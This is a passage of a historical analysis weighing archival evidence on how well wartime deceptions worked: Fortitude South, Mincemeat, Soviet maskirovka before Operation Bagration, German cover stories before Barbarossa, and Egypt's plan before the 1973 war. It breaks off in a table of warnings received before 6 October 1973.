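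The Germans were much more consistent about the army that would carry out the attack. Foreign Armies West credited the First US Army Group with about 25 large formations on 6 June, 27 on 10 June and 28 on 22 June. Before D-Day, German intelligence estimated that there were about 75 large formations in Britain. On 3 July, Rommel's headquarters counted 64 still there and 33 Allied divisions in Normandy. The estimate for Britain had hardly fallen, although the Allies had spent a month sending troops to France.

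This belief affected what the Germans did. In a directive of 7 July, Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army's large reserves to stay in place until it was clear whether the American army group, which the Allies had built up with false reports, would make a second landing or reinforce Normandy. No other document links the deception so directly to a decision. A week later, Rundstedt's successor, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, could not draw up a timetable for moving more of the Fifteenth Army's divisions to Normandy, because his headquarters still expected a major landing.

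The records also show errors in MI5's account. On 20 July the Fifteenth Army had about 18 divisions apart from the 116th Panzer, close to MI5's figure of 19 infantry divisions. But on 14 July Kluge reported that there were no tanks between the Scheldt and the Somme, a stretch that includes Calais. By 21 July the Germans thought a second landing less likely. By the 27th they no longer expected one, and the Fifteenth Army's infantry began moving to Normandy. Daniel and colleagues' estimate that the deception held German forces for six weeks is much closer to the records than MI5's "throughout July and August". Bickell's account puts the decline a little too early, since the directive and the abandoned timetable both date from July.

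MI5 also describes Rundstedt as overruling a proposal from Rommel to move divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy. On 12 June, however, Rommel did nearly the opposite. The Fifteenth Army considered sending the 84th Infantry Division towards Caen, and he refused because he was more worried about the Somme. His chief of staff, Hans Speidel, wrote after the war that by 17 June Rommel no longer believed in a second large landing north of the Seine. Yet on 19 June Speidel signed a report, issued in Rommel's name, that predicted one.

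Rommel may not have accepted the whole Allied story, however. According to the editor's summary of *Rommel's Measures to Counter the Invasion* (1946), by Ruge, the naval liaison officer on Rommel's staff, Rommel expected further landings to relieve the pressure on the Allied troops in Normandy. A commander could expect this while regarding Normandy as the main invasion, and he would still keep troops on other parts of the coast.

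### Whether the divisions could have moved

Barbier is right that bombing badly slowed the Germans, as the journey of the 1st SS Panzer Division shows. Some infantry divisions had to march 150 to 200 kilometres to the front. But slow travel doesn't explain why some divisions never set out. An infantry division that had set out on foot on 10 June would probably have arrived well before the end of the month.

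The divisions that did move are better evidence. In June the Germans urgently needed infantry to relieve the armoured divisions holding the line around Caen. They sent for the 276th Infantry Division from Bayonne, near the Spanish border, the 277th from Narbonne, near the Mediterranean, and an air force field division from the Amsterdam area. If transport had been the main obstacle, they would have begun with the Fifteenth Army's infantry just across the Seine. On 13 July Kluge finally got permission to move the 326th Infantry Division from the coast south of Boulogne, and an advance party reached its new corps in Normandy by the 16th.

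The Germans brought armour from even farther away. On 12 June the high command ordered the 2nd SS Panzer Corps, with two armoured divisions, to France from reserve near Lemberg on the Eastern Front. The Canadian historians explain that any large, first-rate force had to come from the east because the high command was unwilling to weaken the Fifteenth Army.

Bombing and deception also made each other more effective. The slower a division's journey, the more it cost the Germans to release it late.

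### What the Germans would have believed anyway

Barbier's other argument is harder to answer. The Germans had their own reasons for expecting a landing near Calais and would surely have kept some forces north of the Seine in June even without the Allies' false reports.

The argument weakens as the battle goes on. By 3 July the Germans thought they were facing 33 divisions in Normandy, and the analysts at Rommel's headquarters thought another 64 were still in England. An analyst who knew that Eisenhower had started with fewer than 40 would have concluded that only about half a dozen of those were left in England, along with any that had arrived since. That would have been enough for a raid or a diversion, but hardly for a second invasion.

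The deception therefore probably made its largest difference in July, even though the Germans were more alarmed in June. In June, their old reasons for expecting a landing near Calais could have kept many of the divisions there on their own. Those reasons were just as good in July, but there was no longer an army in England to carry out such a landing, and only the false count hid this. Without the false count, the Germans might still have taken a week or two to give up a long-held belief, so nobody can say how many divisions they would have moved, or when.

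### The reinforcement of Greece

The same problem arises with Mincemeat, because Hitler already feared for the Balkans. The Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section cites Walter Warlimont, deputy chief of the German high command's operations staff, who reconstructed the high command's thinking in the spring of 1943. According to Warlimont, Hitler expected the Allies to occupy Sardinia to bring Rome within range, but he expected and feared an attack on the Balkans most. The letters on the body pointed to the same two places. The high command also made a plan, Constantin, to send divisions to the Balkans from other fronts if needed.

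The timing does not show whether the Mincemeat letters changed German decisions either. The letters reached Berlin in the same week that the last Axis forces in Tunisia surrendered. Warlimont thought the high command turned its full attention to the rest of the Mediterranean only after that defeat, so the Germans would have been reviewing their defences in Greece in mid-May even without the letters.

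The best evidence that the deception changed a German decision is the 1st Panzer Division's move to the Peloponnese. A general fear for the Balkans could have led Hitler to strengthen Crete, the Aegean islands or the area around Salonika instead. The Mincemeat letters and Barclay's false plans pointed to the Peloponnese, and Hitler decided to send armour there within a week of citing the letters. No comparable record connects his decisions in June 1944 with Garbo or Brutus.

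The letters explain much less of the wider build-up in the Balkans, which had begun before the body came ashore. If deception did cause much of it, that was probably due mostly to the longer effort by Clarke's staff in Cairo to exaggerate Allied strength in the region.

### Belief, action and benefit

Measured against the deceiver's three goals, the evidence for both operations becomes weaker at each step.

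| Goal | Fortitude South | Mincemeat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Strong evidence that the Germans believed in a large unused army in England. They were much less settled on Calais after D-Day. | Strong evidence that the high command and Hitler accepted the threat to Greece. They were less sure about Sardinia. |
| Action | Strong evidence that the belief kept infantry north of the Seine until late July. Weak evidence that one agent's message halted the 1st SS Panzer Division. | Good evidence for the move of the 1st Panzer Division to Greece. Weak evidence for the rest of the build-up in the Balkans. |
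| Benefit | Probable, but of unknown size | Uncertain |

Fortitude South's most likely benefit was that the Germans in Normandy ran short of infantry. Between 6 June and 7 July Rommel's army group lost 100,089 men and received 8,395 replacements. On 20 June Hitler ordered an attack by six armoured divisions around Balleroy, southwest of Bayeux. Two of these divisions were already holding the front, and infantry had to relieve them first. The infantry was still on the road when the British attacked west of Caen on 25 June, and the Germans had to use the newly arrived armour piecemeal to stop them. A few of the Fifteenth Army's divisions might have arrived in time to free that armour.

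The German attack might have failed anyway. On 24 June the generals who were to carry it out agreed that their tanks would probably bog down under fire from Allied warships, and Allied aircraft had been disrupting German movements since D-Day. MI5 quotes the judgement in the official British history of wartime intelligence that the divisions kept near Calais "really might have tipped the balance". In a review of Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies*, released by the CIA, Bowen is more cautious about the Allied deceptions as a whole. He has little doubt that they saved many lives and thinks success would probably have come later without them, but he suspects that calling them decisive is an exaggeration. The German records fit his view better, because they show several reasons for the defeat besides a serious shortage of infantry.

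Casualty figures from D-Day itself are a poor measure of Fortitude's benefit. Maxmin credits Fortitude for the Allies' light losses at Utah Beach, which were fewer than 600 casualties. But the troops landed about 2,000 yards south of their intended beach, and the resistance might have been stiffer at the right one. Utah was also on the Cotentin, which the Germans had reinforced in May.

Mincemeat led the Germans to move the 1st Panzer Division from France to Greece, but it is unclear how much this helped the Allies in Sicily. Hitler might otherwise have left the division in France or sent it to Russia. The 90th Panzer Grenadier Division in Sardinia was much closer to Sicily, so keeping it away from the landing was probably the more direct benefit. But Sardinia was a plausible target that the Germans would have had to guard anyway, and Italian admirals had their own reasons for expecting an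 attack there.

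## Soviet maskirovka before Operation Bagration, 1944

In June 1944, while German commanders in France waited for a fictitious army, the Red Army hid several armies in Belorussia from the Germans. Operation Bagration, the Soviet offensive there, began on 22 June and destroyed most of Army Group Centre, the German force that held the region. The Germans had expected the main Soviet attack of the summer farther south.

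### Deception as part of the plan

Soviet officers called their method of deception maskirovka, a word often translated as "camouflage" but much broader in meaning. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985) lists concealment, simulation, misinformation and feints, all of which the Red Army had included in its 1939 regulations. After receiving a task, a Soviet commander heard his staff's suggestions and announced a short decision, which the staff developed into a full plan. The decision included maskirovka, so the staff planned it together with the attack.

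Battalions and divisions mostly tried to stay hidden. Armies and fronts (groups of armies) planned larger deceptions to surprise the enemy, and the General Staff in Moscow did the same for whole campaigns.

The Red Army took years to become good at deception. *Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989), a Soviet work that the US Air Force published in translation, describes a failure as late as January 1944. One front set up 126 dummy tanks to disguise the departure of the 5th Guards Tank Army, but Soviet units broke radio discipline, and German signals intelligence traced the army's headquarters as it moved north. When the same army moved to Belorussia a few months later, the Germans did not notice. Pirnie places what seems to be the January display of dummy tanks in the preparations for Bagration, probably by mistake.

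### Why the Germans looked south

Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence branch for the Soviet front, issued its forecast on 3 May. *The Collapse of the Center*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, summarises it from the German records. The analysts thought the Soviets could either strike from the northern Ukraine through Warsaw to the Baltic, cutting off two German army groups, or advance through Romania and Hungary into the Balkans. They predicted the second offensive because they thought the Soviets would doubt they had the tactical skill for the first. They expected the front north of the Pripyat Marshes, including most of Army Group Centre's sector, to stay quiet. Bacon quotes their chief, Reinhard Gehlen, as promising the army group a "calm summer".

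This was a reasonable forecast. According to *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations* (Connor, 1987), a Soviet commission had considered both offensives in April. It also thought the drive to the Baltic was beyond the Red Army. It rejected the Balkans because an advance there led away from Germany and would leave strong German forces on its flank. The commission then chose a third option, a direct attack on Belorussia, and Stalin approved it by 12 April.

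The Germans had several reasons to overlook that option. Army Group Centre had held its front through the winter, and in April the Soviets opposite it lacked the numerical advantage they usually wanted before attacking. Forests and marshes made the region difficult for tanks. Germany's allies in the Balkans were wavering, which made an advance there more attractive for the Soviets. Above all, the Germans judged where the next offensive would come by locating the Soviet tank armies, the large armoured forces that exploited breakthroughs. In April all five were in Ukraine.

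The tank armies were in the south because they had been fighting there all winter, not because Soviet deceivers had planted them as evidence. According to *The Collapse of the Center*, the Soviets only had to build up the centre "without too much disturbing" an impression the Germans already had. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the German commanders started with high odds on the false site, and the deceivers' main job was to keep accurate evidence from them.

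### The measures, from April to June

The build-up in Belorussia began around 1 May. Matsulenko and colleagues report that only Stalin, his deputy, the chief of the General Staff and the chief's deputy knew the whole plan. At each front, two or three officers worked out that front's part of the plan and usually reported to the commander in person.

On 3 May the General Staff ordered the 3rd Ukrainian Front, near the Moldavian border, to simulate eight or nine rifle divisions with tanks and artillery behind its right flank. The display was to last from 5 to 15 June. The front had to place real anti-aircraft guns beside the dummy tanks, keep real fighter aircraft patrolling overhead, and photograph the display from the air to check that it looked convincing. The 3rd Baltic Front received a similar order for an area south of Pskov, far to the north of Belorussia.

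On 29 May the high command sent the four fronts that would attack in Belorussia a long list of rules:

- Troops could move only at night, except for small groups in weather too bad for flying.
- Newly arrived units had to keep radio silence, and most of their pilots could not fly over German territory.
- Artillery had to keep to its existing firing schedule.
- Anti-aircraft guns could not fire in mass at a single reconnaissance aircraft, since heavy fire would suggest that there was something to protect.
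- Troops in the attack sectors had to build defensive works, including false minefields, and army newspapers had to write about defence.

Staff officers inspected the camouflage from the air every day, and the fronts reported the results to Moscow at ten each evening.

Rail traffic was harder to hide, because more than 75,000 wagonloads of troops, supplies and ammunition went to the four fronts in the first three weeks of June. The Daily Telegraph (2024) describes trains that carried men and equipment forward at night and returned by day with dummy tanks and guns in full view of German aircraft. Pilots would have seen what looked like armour leaving. Marshal Rokossovsky, who commanded the 1st Belorussian Front, recalled the same trick. His troops also fired real guns from secondary positions, then withdrew them and left dummies in their place.

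The last measures hid the place and scale of the attack. The Red Army attacked Finland on 10 June, which drew attention north. From 20 June the high command ordered fronts well outside Belorussia to make probing attacks at the same time as the fronts inside it. More than 60 detachments took part along over 1,000 kilometres of front, so the probes in Belorussia did not stand out. The main attacks then began on different days between 22 and 24 June, which made them look like separate local actions.

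### Where the German tanks went

In early May, Army Group Centre was worried about heavy rail traffic south of the marshes and reinforced the LVI Panzer Corps, at the southern end of its line near Kovel, with tanks and artillery. Field Marshal Walter Model, who commanded the neighbouring Army Group North Ukraine, wanted the corps for an attack of his own and asked Hitler for it on 15 May. Reports from Model's headquarters then persuaded the intelligence analysts that the coming Soviet offensive would miss Army Group Centre completely, and on 20 May Hitler gave Model the corps. *LVI Panzerkorps*, a guide to captured German records, dates the formal change of command to 30 May.

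When Army Group Centre gave up the corps, it handed over only 6% of its front but lost 15% of its divisions, 33% of its heavy artillery and 88% of its tanks. When the Soviets attacked, it had three panzer or panzer grenadier divisions, while the two army groups to the south had 18. The air force supporting it had 275 fighters and ground-attack aircraft, compared with 670 in the south.

This transfer was the most damaging German decision before the battle, but the Soviet displays cannot have caused it. Hitler made the decision more than two weeks before the false concentrations were due to appear, and nine days before the high command issued its rules for Belorussia. Concealment probably did help, because the build-up opposite Army Group Centre had been under way for almost three weeks and the Germans had not seen it. If they had known about it, Hitler would have had a strong reason to refuse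 Model.

### What the Germans saw

On 30 May the German Ninth Army, in the southern part of Army Group Centre's line, reported Soviet forces gathering north of Rogachev. Two other armies in the group later detected preparations too. A captured Soviet pilot confirmed rumours that Marshal Zhukov was in command. Prisoners reported that their political instructors were stressing that the first objective was to recover all Soviet territory, and Belorussia was the largest part still in German hands. On the night of 19 June partisans laid more than 5,000 mines on roads and railways behind the German lines.

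The German estimates changed during these weeks, but none of them put the main attack in Belorussia.

| Date | Where German intelligence expected the main attack | What it expected for Army Group Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | The Balkans | A quiet front |
| 12 May | The Balkans, with another large force attacking towards Lvov, Lublin and Brest | A possible threat to its southern end |
| About 20 May | The south, including an offensive north of the Carpathians | The offensive would miss it |
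| 2–3 June | The south | The build-up was "apparently a deception" |
| 14 June | Army Group North Ukraine | A preliminary attack, at the same time as one on Army Group South Ukraine |

By 14 June the analysts expected an attack on Army Group Centre. They misjudged its size and purpose, partly because they relied most on locating tank armies and had found none in Belorussia. Dunn (2000), in *Soviet Blitzkrieg*, notes that their maps still showed the 5th Guards Tank Army in the south on the day the offensive began. The Germans also missed two groups of cavalry and armour that were almost as strong as tank armies. Many of the other additions were single tank brigades and assault-gun regiments, or replacements for divisions already at the front. These attracted little attention individually, though together they helped to quadruple the number of tanks and self-propelled guns in the four fronts.

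The Daily Telegraph reports that six tank armies moved from Ukraine to Belorussia, but the military studies name only the 5th Guards Tank Army in the main attack. Moving six tank armies would have given the Germans a much better chance of noticing.

Once German analysts took the build-up in Belorussia for a deception, further reports of troops there did little to contradict their forecast. They seem to have come up with this explanation themselves, whereas the British had to plant a similar one in the Mincemeat letters.

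Dunn writes that for several days after the attack began, the German high command suspected a trick to draw its reserves away from Kovel and from Ostrov, in the north. On 23 June it refused to take divisions from Army Group North Ukraine. According to Pirnie, it did not recognize that the Soviets were aiming for Minsk, the Belorussian capital, until 28 June, when they had already broken through.

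### Deception or German error

Dunn credits an elaborate Soviet deception with convincing Hitler that the main attack would come at Kovel. *The Collapse of the Center* puts more of the blame on the Germans, arguing that they added a "self-induced delusion" to the Soviet deception and expected the attack in the northern Ukraine because they were ready to meet it there. The dates favour this view, because Foreign Armies East first forecast a southern offensive on the same day that the General Staff ordered the false concentrations.

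The display near Moldavia suggested an advance into Romania, but by mid-June the German high command was paying less attention to the Balkans and more to the area around Lvov. The display may have sustained some concern about Romania, since the analysts still expected a preliminary attack there. The northern display may have been more effective, because Ostrov is close to the area the 3rd Baltic Front was using.

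The Germans were concentrating on Lvov partly because three real tank armies stood opposite it, a far more convincing threat than dummies could have posed. These armies attacked on 13 July, so the Germans were right to expect a large offensive there, but wrong about which attack would come first and which was the main one. The Soviets could use the tank armies to hold German attention in June because they needed them in the same place in July.

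The strongest argument that the deception worked is that the Germans failed to find some of the Soviet armies. German intelligence treated a tank army as the sign of a major offensive, so finding one near Vitebsk might well have changed its forecast. The 6th Guards Army also moved undetected to a position northwest of Vitebsk, and its attack there completely surprised the German Third Panzer Army.

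Some Soviet claims are weaker. Matsulenko and colleagues conclude that a captured German general, Heine, had mistaken a feint for incompetence. They quote his complaint that the Russians had prepared clumsily near Rogachev, moving in daylight where his men could count everything. But by their own account, one of the 1st Belorussian Front's two main attacks started near Rogachev, so Heine had expected a strong attack in roughly the right place.

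Better intelligence might not have saved Army Group Centre. On 22 June the Ninth Army's commander, Hans Jordan, wrote in its war diary that the forces in front of him were preparing the main Soviet offensive of the year. He thought his army could stop them, but not under orders to hold every position rigidly. He had repeatedly told the army group this, and its staff had replied by citing the high command's orders. Ernst Busch, the army group's commander, had flown to Germany on 20 June on administrative business and was still there when the attack began. Three days into the offensive, he refused Jordan permission to pull his main force out of a closing trap.

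The Soviets also had 1.2 million combat troops in the attack zone, against an army group of just over 700,000, and at least ten times as many tanks, guns and aircraft at the points of attack. They would probably have broken through even if the Germans had guessed correctly. With more armour in reserve, the Germans might have slowed the advance and saved some of the surrounded divisions. The Hoover Institution puts German casualties in the operation at 400,000. Even with surprise, the Soviets had 180,000 killed and missing over the two months, and more than half a million wounded or sick.

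### How the Soviet method differed from the British

The Soviets deceived the Germans mainly by shaping what they could observe for themselves, whereas the British relied on double agents to tell a false story and on Ultra to learn whether the Germans believed it. By this stage of the war, German intelligence in the east depended on radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents in territory the Red Army had retaken. The Soviets responded with radio silence, night marches, dummies and a ban on contact between soldiers and local people.

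Fortitude South made the Germans count divisions that did not exist, whereas the Soviets in Belorussia wanted them to count too few. Bacon reports that the Germans routinely underestimated Soviet attacking strength by half.

Soviet displays could require many troops and much equipment. In July, before the attack on Lvov, the 1st Guards Army simulated a tank army and a tank corps farther south, using several battalions of engineers, two rifle regiments, real tanks and hundreds of dummies. The Soviets counted 68 German reconnaissance flights over the false areas and 2,900 shells fired at them. They could tell from these counts that the Germans had noticed the display, but not whether German commanders believed it.

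The Soviets had no direct access to Ultra decrypts, although the British passed on some information from them, and partisans behind the German lines reported troop movements. Daily inspection flights showed the Soviets what a German pilot might see, but not what German headquarters had concluded. The Soviets could manage with less feedback in 1944 because they did not need to adjust a complicated story. As long as the German armour stayed south of the marshes, they could carry on as planned, even without knowing why it was there.

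## Surprise attacks on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973

In Sicily, Normandy and Belorussia, the defenders expected an attack and had to work out where it would come. Stalin in June 1941 and Israel's leaders in October 1973 believed that no attack was imminent. The attackers had massed near the border, where the defenders could see them, and needed the defenders to keep doing nothing.

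### What Stalin expected

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939. By the spring of 1941 Stalin knew German divisions were gathering near his border, but he had several reasons to think they would not attack soon. *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, discusses these reasons.

Stalin did not believe Hitler would attack the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, describes this belief as a deduction. Stalin could not see why Hitler would make such a serious mistake, and he trusted this reasoning more than his agents' reports.

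Hitler had already decided not to wait for the war with Britain to end. His directive of 18 December 1940, *Operation Barbarossa*, told German forces to be ready to crush the Soviet Union "even before the conclusion of the war against England". According to Cynthia Roberts, one of the reviewers in the round table, Hitler also wanted to avoid a war on two fronts and concluded that he had to defeat the Soviet Union before the United States joined Britain.

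Stalin also expected Hitler to demand territory or raw materials before attacking. The American diplomat Averell Harriman later explained that Stalin was willing to concede more, and so assumed Hitler would negotiate again before using force. Hitler had made demands of Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland before sending in troops, so this was a reasonable guess in 1939. It was less reasonable by 1941, after Germany had invaded Belgium, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia without an ultimatum.

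Finally, Stalin feared that someone would provoke a war that Hitler did not want. Roberts suggests that Stalin was thinking of 1914, when Russia's mobilisation led Germany to mobilise too. He suspected that Britain was sending him warnings so that he would mobilise and Germany would have to attack. He also thought Hitler was restraining his generals. In Poland in 1939, German units had crossed the line agreed with the Soviets, and Hitler had ordered them back over their commanders' objections.

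This last fear made Stalin's position especially dangerous because he thought that taking precautions could cause the attack. A leader who only doubts that an attack is coming may still take precautions in case he is wrong. When Stalin's generals Timoshenko and Zhukov proposed striking first, he reportedly asked Zhukov whether he had lost his mind and wanted to provoke the Germans.

### The German cover stories

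The Germans could not hide a build-up of this size, so they tried to disguise its purpose. The Nuremberg trial record for 10 December 1945, which PHDN reproduces, includes an order to carry out the concentration for Barbarossa "as a feint for Sea Lion and the subsidiary measure Marita". Sea Lion was the planned invasion of Britain, and Marita was the attack on Greece. The Germans wanted anyone who noticed the divisions in the east to think they were there to mislead the British.

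In February 1941 the German high command added two simulated operations, Shark and Harpoon, which Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes as false preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. Khristoforov's *Первые дни войны по документам Центрального архива ФСБ России*, a study based on the files of the Soviet security services, reports that the Germans also kept most of their strike aircraft in the west until the last days before the attack. This helped to support the story that Germany would invade Britain, and concealed the size of the air force that would attack the Soviet Union.

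German officials also spread the idea that Hitler would use the troops in the east to extract concessions and would deliver an ultimatum first. They circulated remarks, attributed to Hitler or the high command, that fighting Britain and the Soviet Union at the same time would be suicidal.

| What Stalin believed | What encouraged the belief | Evidence he could explain away |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler would finish the war with Britain first | False preparations to invade Britain, aircraft kept in the west, and planted remarks about the folly of a two-front war | The movement of divisions to the east |
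| Hitler would make demands before attacking | Planted rumours of concessions and an ultimatum | The concentration of troops on the border |
| Britain or the German generals wanted to provoke a war | Mostly events the Germans had not arranged, including Britain's own warnings | Warnings from abroad and German flights over Soviet territory |

The story about Britain and the story about an ultimatum explained the same troops differently, but Stalin did not have to choose between them. Under either story, he could expect some notice before any fighting.

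The ultimatum story worked in much the same way as the claim in the Mincemeat letters that Sicily was only a cover target. Hitler would send a large army to the border whether he meant to threaten Stalin or to attack him. Counting more divisions could therefore show that the danger was growing, but not which of the two he intended.

Hitler may also have lied to Stalin directly. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, reprinted two secret letters in his book *What Stalin Knew*. In them, Hitler told Stalin that he had moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain. He gave his word "as a head of state" that Germany would not attack. Steury (2006), reviewing the book, concedes that some readers may doubt the letters are authentic but thinks they are hard to dismiss. The other evidence of a German deception does not depend on the letters.

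Some of the most reassuring signals came from Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, who sincerely wanted to prevent a war and tried to arrange a meeting between Hitler and Stalin. Times Higher Education's *Hitler's ideal war weapon* explains that Stalin believed the German leadership had a war party and a peace party. Schulenburg did belong to a sort of peace party, but it had no influence on Hitler's intentions.

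### The warnings

By one count that Steury cites, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported the existence of Hitler's directive ten days after he signed it. In early April 1941, state security learned that the German air staff had approved its final plan for the attack. Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, also received reports of German preparations from Paris, London and Prague.

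German aircraft had been photographing Soviet airfields and defences for months. On 15 April a Soviet fighter forced one down near Rovno, in western Ukraine. The crew blew it up, but Soviet investigators recovered cameras, torn maps and film of a railway station. Six days later the Soviet government handed the German embassy a list of 80 airspace violations. Khristoforov reports 185 between October 1940 and 10 June 1941, almost half of them since the start of May. Border guards recorded another 104 from the German side between then and 21 June.

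Stalin should have learned more from these flights than from the number of divisions. Photographs of airfields and railway stations are somewhat useful to a government that only wants to apply pressure, but much more useful to one choosing targets to bomb.

Reports from Stalin's officials often contained accurate facts and a reassuring conclusion. One example is the report that the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, sent Stalin on 2 June, which is listed among the released Soviet documents in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. According to Anderson's (2000) review of Gorodetsky's book *Grand Delusion*, Beria described the German deployments in detail but concluded that Germany would probably attack only after reaching an agreement with Britain.

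Beria's conclusion reflected a fear that had grown since May, when Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess flew to Britain on his own peace mission. The British fed that fear by using the flight to keep Moscow guessing whether they were negotiating with Germany. Gorodetsky thinks they hoped to discourage Stalin from making his own deal with Hitler. The deception gave Stalin another reason to distrust Britain's genuine warnings.

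On 17 June Stalin summoned Fitin to the Kremlin to discuss a report from a German agent who worked in the Air Ministry. In his translated memoir, *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, Fitin (2015) recalls that Stalin asked what kind of man the agent was. Fitin vouched for him. After a long pause Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed his visitors. They asked Berlin to check the report, but the Germans attacked before an answer came.

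Fitin wrote in 1970 that the report had included 22 June as the date of the attack. The text that the Russian archives later released contains no date, only a warning that German preparations were complete and a blow could come at any time. He may have added the date in hindsight. The report was accurate even without it, but Stalin rejected it because he suspected deception.

Fitin also writes that on 21 June Stalin ordered the army's border formations to prepare for combat. The order that reached the border districts that night still warned commanders not to respond to provocations.

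This warning may have added to the air force's heavy losses in the Baltic region. Its commander there, General Ionov, said he was ordered at about 3 a.m. on 22 June to launch his aircraft immediately, but that the district commander cancelled the order half an hour later, suspecting a German provocation. Ionov's force lost 133 aircraft that day. His account comes from the file of a criminal case against him, so he had reason to blame someone else, but losses elsewhere were no lighter. Khristoforov puts the first day's total at 1,200 Soviet aircraft, 900 of them on the ground.

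### Whaley, Gorodetsky and Murphy

Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, blamed Stalin for the disaster, saying he had ignored good warnings. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley argued instead that Hitler achieved surprise through deliberate deception. He considered the "ultimatum stratagem" especially important because it gave Stalin one clear but false interpretation of confusing evidence.

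Whaley wrote before the Soviet archives opened. Gorodetsky, who used them in the 1990s, put more weight on Stalin's reasoning. In Gorodetsky's view, Stalin had sensible assumptions about Germany, which ambiguous intelligence seemed to support, and he imagined that Hitler thought much as he did. As the danger grew, Stalin tried to appease Hitler, and his intelligence officers adjusted their reports to suit this policy.

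Murphy, who used three published collections of Soviet documents, thought the intelligence was much clearer. HistoryNet quotes him saying that German preparations were so well known in Moscow that even Stalin's "most sycophantic collaborators" struggled to stop the reports. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence until 1940, told Stalin the truth, and Stalin had him shot. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered unwelcome reports and prospered.

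Steury agrees with Murphy that Stalin's intelligence services served him well, but thinks Murphy counts too many reports as warnings. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Stalin also had little reason to trust Churchill, who stood to gain a great deal from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, likewise found that the reports did not all agree.

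Haslam objects to Gorodetsky's picture of a rational Stalin. By 1941 Stalin had killed many of his best foreign intelligence officers, and throughout 1940 Moscow had no contact with its agents in London. His subordinates were afraid to question his assumptions because he might have them shot. Even if Stalin reasoned carefully from the reports he received, he could still be responsible for their poor quality.

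The British also misread the German build-up. According to Gorodetsky, British intelligence thought until the end of May that the Germans were putting pressure on Stalin before negotiating with him. Stalin's error was therefore natural for much of the spring, but he persisted in it after the British had changed their minds. The comparison is imperfect, since the British could read some German military signals and Stalin had no agent close to Hitler. Still, it suggests that the German stories and the ambiguous evidence explain Stalin's mistake better in April than in mid-June.

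Whaley's and Murphy's accounts are compatible on the main point. The Germans supplied explanations for the build-up, and Stalin punished or ignored the people who might have shown him that they were false. Even without the German deception, he would probably have doubted that an attack was coming, because his belief about a two-front war came from his own view of Germany's interests. The deception's most likely contribution was the ultimatum story, which gave him a way to interpret the troops he could see.

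The Red Army would have suffered a severe defeat even with a correct forecast. Roberts points out that its plans placed most of its forces close to the border, where the Germans could surround them. Soviet planners also assumed they would have several weeks to mobilise before the main battles began. An earlier alert could have saved many of the aircraft on the ground, but the army could not have corrected those plans in a few days.

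### The Conception

In 1973 Israel depended on its military intelligence directorate, Aman, for warning of a war. Aman's analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, above all at its airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called these two assumptions the Conception.

The assumption about Egypt came from excellent intelligence. In 1967 Israeli aircraft had destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and Egypt's leaders did not want to fight again until they could prevent another such attack. They asked the Soviet Union for long-range aircraft and missiles. Israel learned of this partly from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan had offered to spy for Israel in 1970 and gave secret Egyptian documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

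The Conception therefore described Egyptian policy fairly accurately until about October 1972. That month, President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. He replaced his war minister, who opposed the idea. Under the new plan, the army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a narrow strip on the other side, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect it. Egypt no longer needed to destroy Israel's airfields first.

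The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph reports in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that Marwan told the Mossad about this change as well, but Aman's analysts still judged Egypt by the old condition. The assumption about Syria remained correct, because Egypt and Syria planned to attack together. But it made the mistake about Egypt more serious, because as long as the analysts thought Egypt would stay at peace, they could discount almost anything the Syrian army did.

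A false alarm in the spring then strengthened Aman's reputation. Marwan and other sources warned of a war in May 1973. Aman thought it unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, disagreed and raised the army's readiness. No attack came, so Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, seemed to have been right, and some Israelis thought Elazar had wasted a lot of money.

### The Egyptian plan

Egypt had to bring five infantry divisions and their bridging equipment up to the canal, in full view of Israeli observers on the other bank. Its planners made these preparations look like routine training by an army that was not ready to fight:

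- **Exercises:** The army regularly held large manoeuvres near the canal. It announced another exercise for the first week of October 1973.
- **Mobilisations:** Egypt had repeatedly called up its reservists and sent them home again. It told the men it called up in late September that they would soon be released.
- **Demobilisation:** On 4 October, two days before the attack, the army announced that it was releasing some of these reservists.
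- **Signs of unreadiness:** Newspapers reported that officers could take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca. Soldiers fished and swam in the canal without helmets or weapons. Egypt also encouraged stories that it could not maintain its Soviet equipment after expelling thousands of Soviet advisers in 1972.
- **Normal diplomacy:** The government went on announcing ordinary official business, including a visit by Romania's defence minister planned for 8 October.

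Most Egyptian soldiers learned only on the day of the attack that the exercise was cover for a real one, so few of them could have given the plan away.

The signs of unreadiness matched what many Israelis already thought of the Egyptian army after its defeat in 1967. It is less clear whether Egypt's planners knew the exact terms of the Conception, but they could exploit Israeli confidence either way.

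### The last days before 6 October

The warnings came from several directions, and most of them had an innocent explanation.

| Date in 1973 | What happened | How the Israelis interpreted it or responded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Israeli pilots shot down about a dozen Syrian fighters | Aman explained Syria's later build-up as fear of another Israeli attack, or preparation for a limited reprisal |
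| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Aman still thought Syria would not fight without Egypt |
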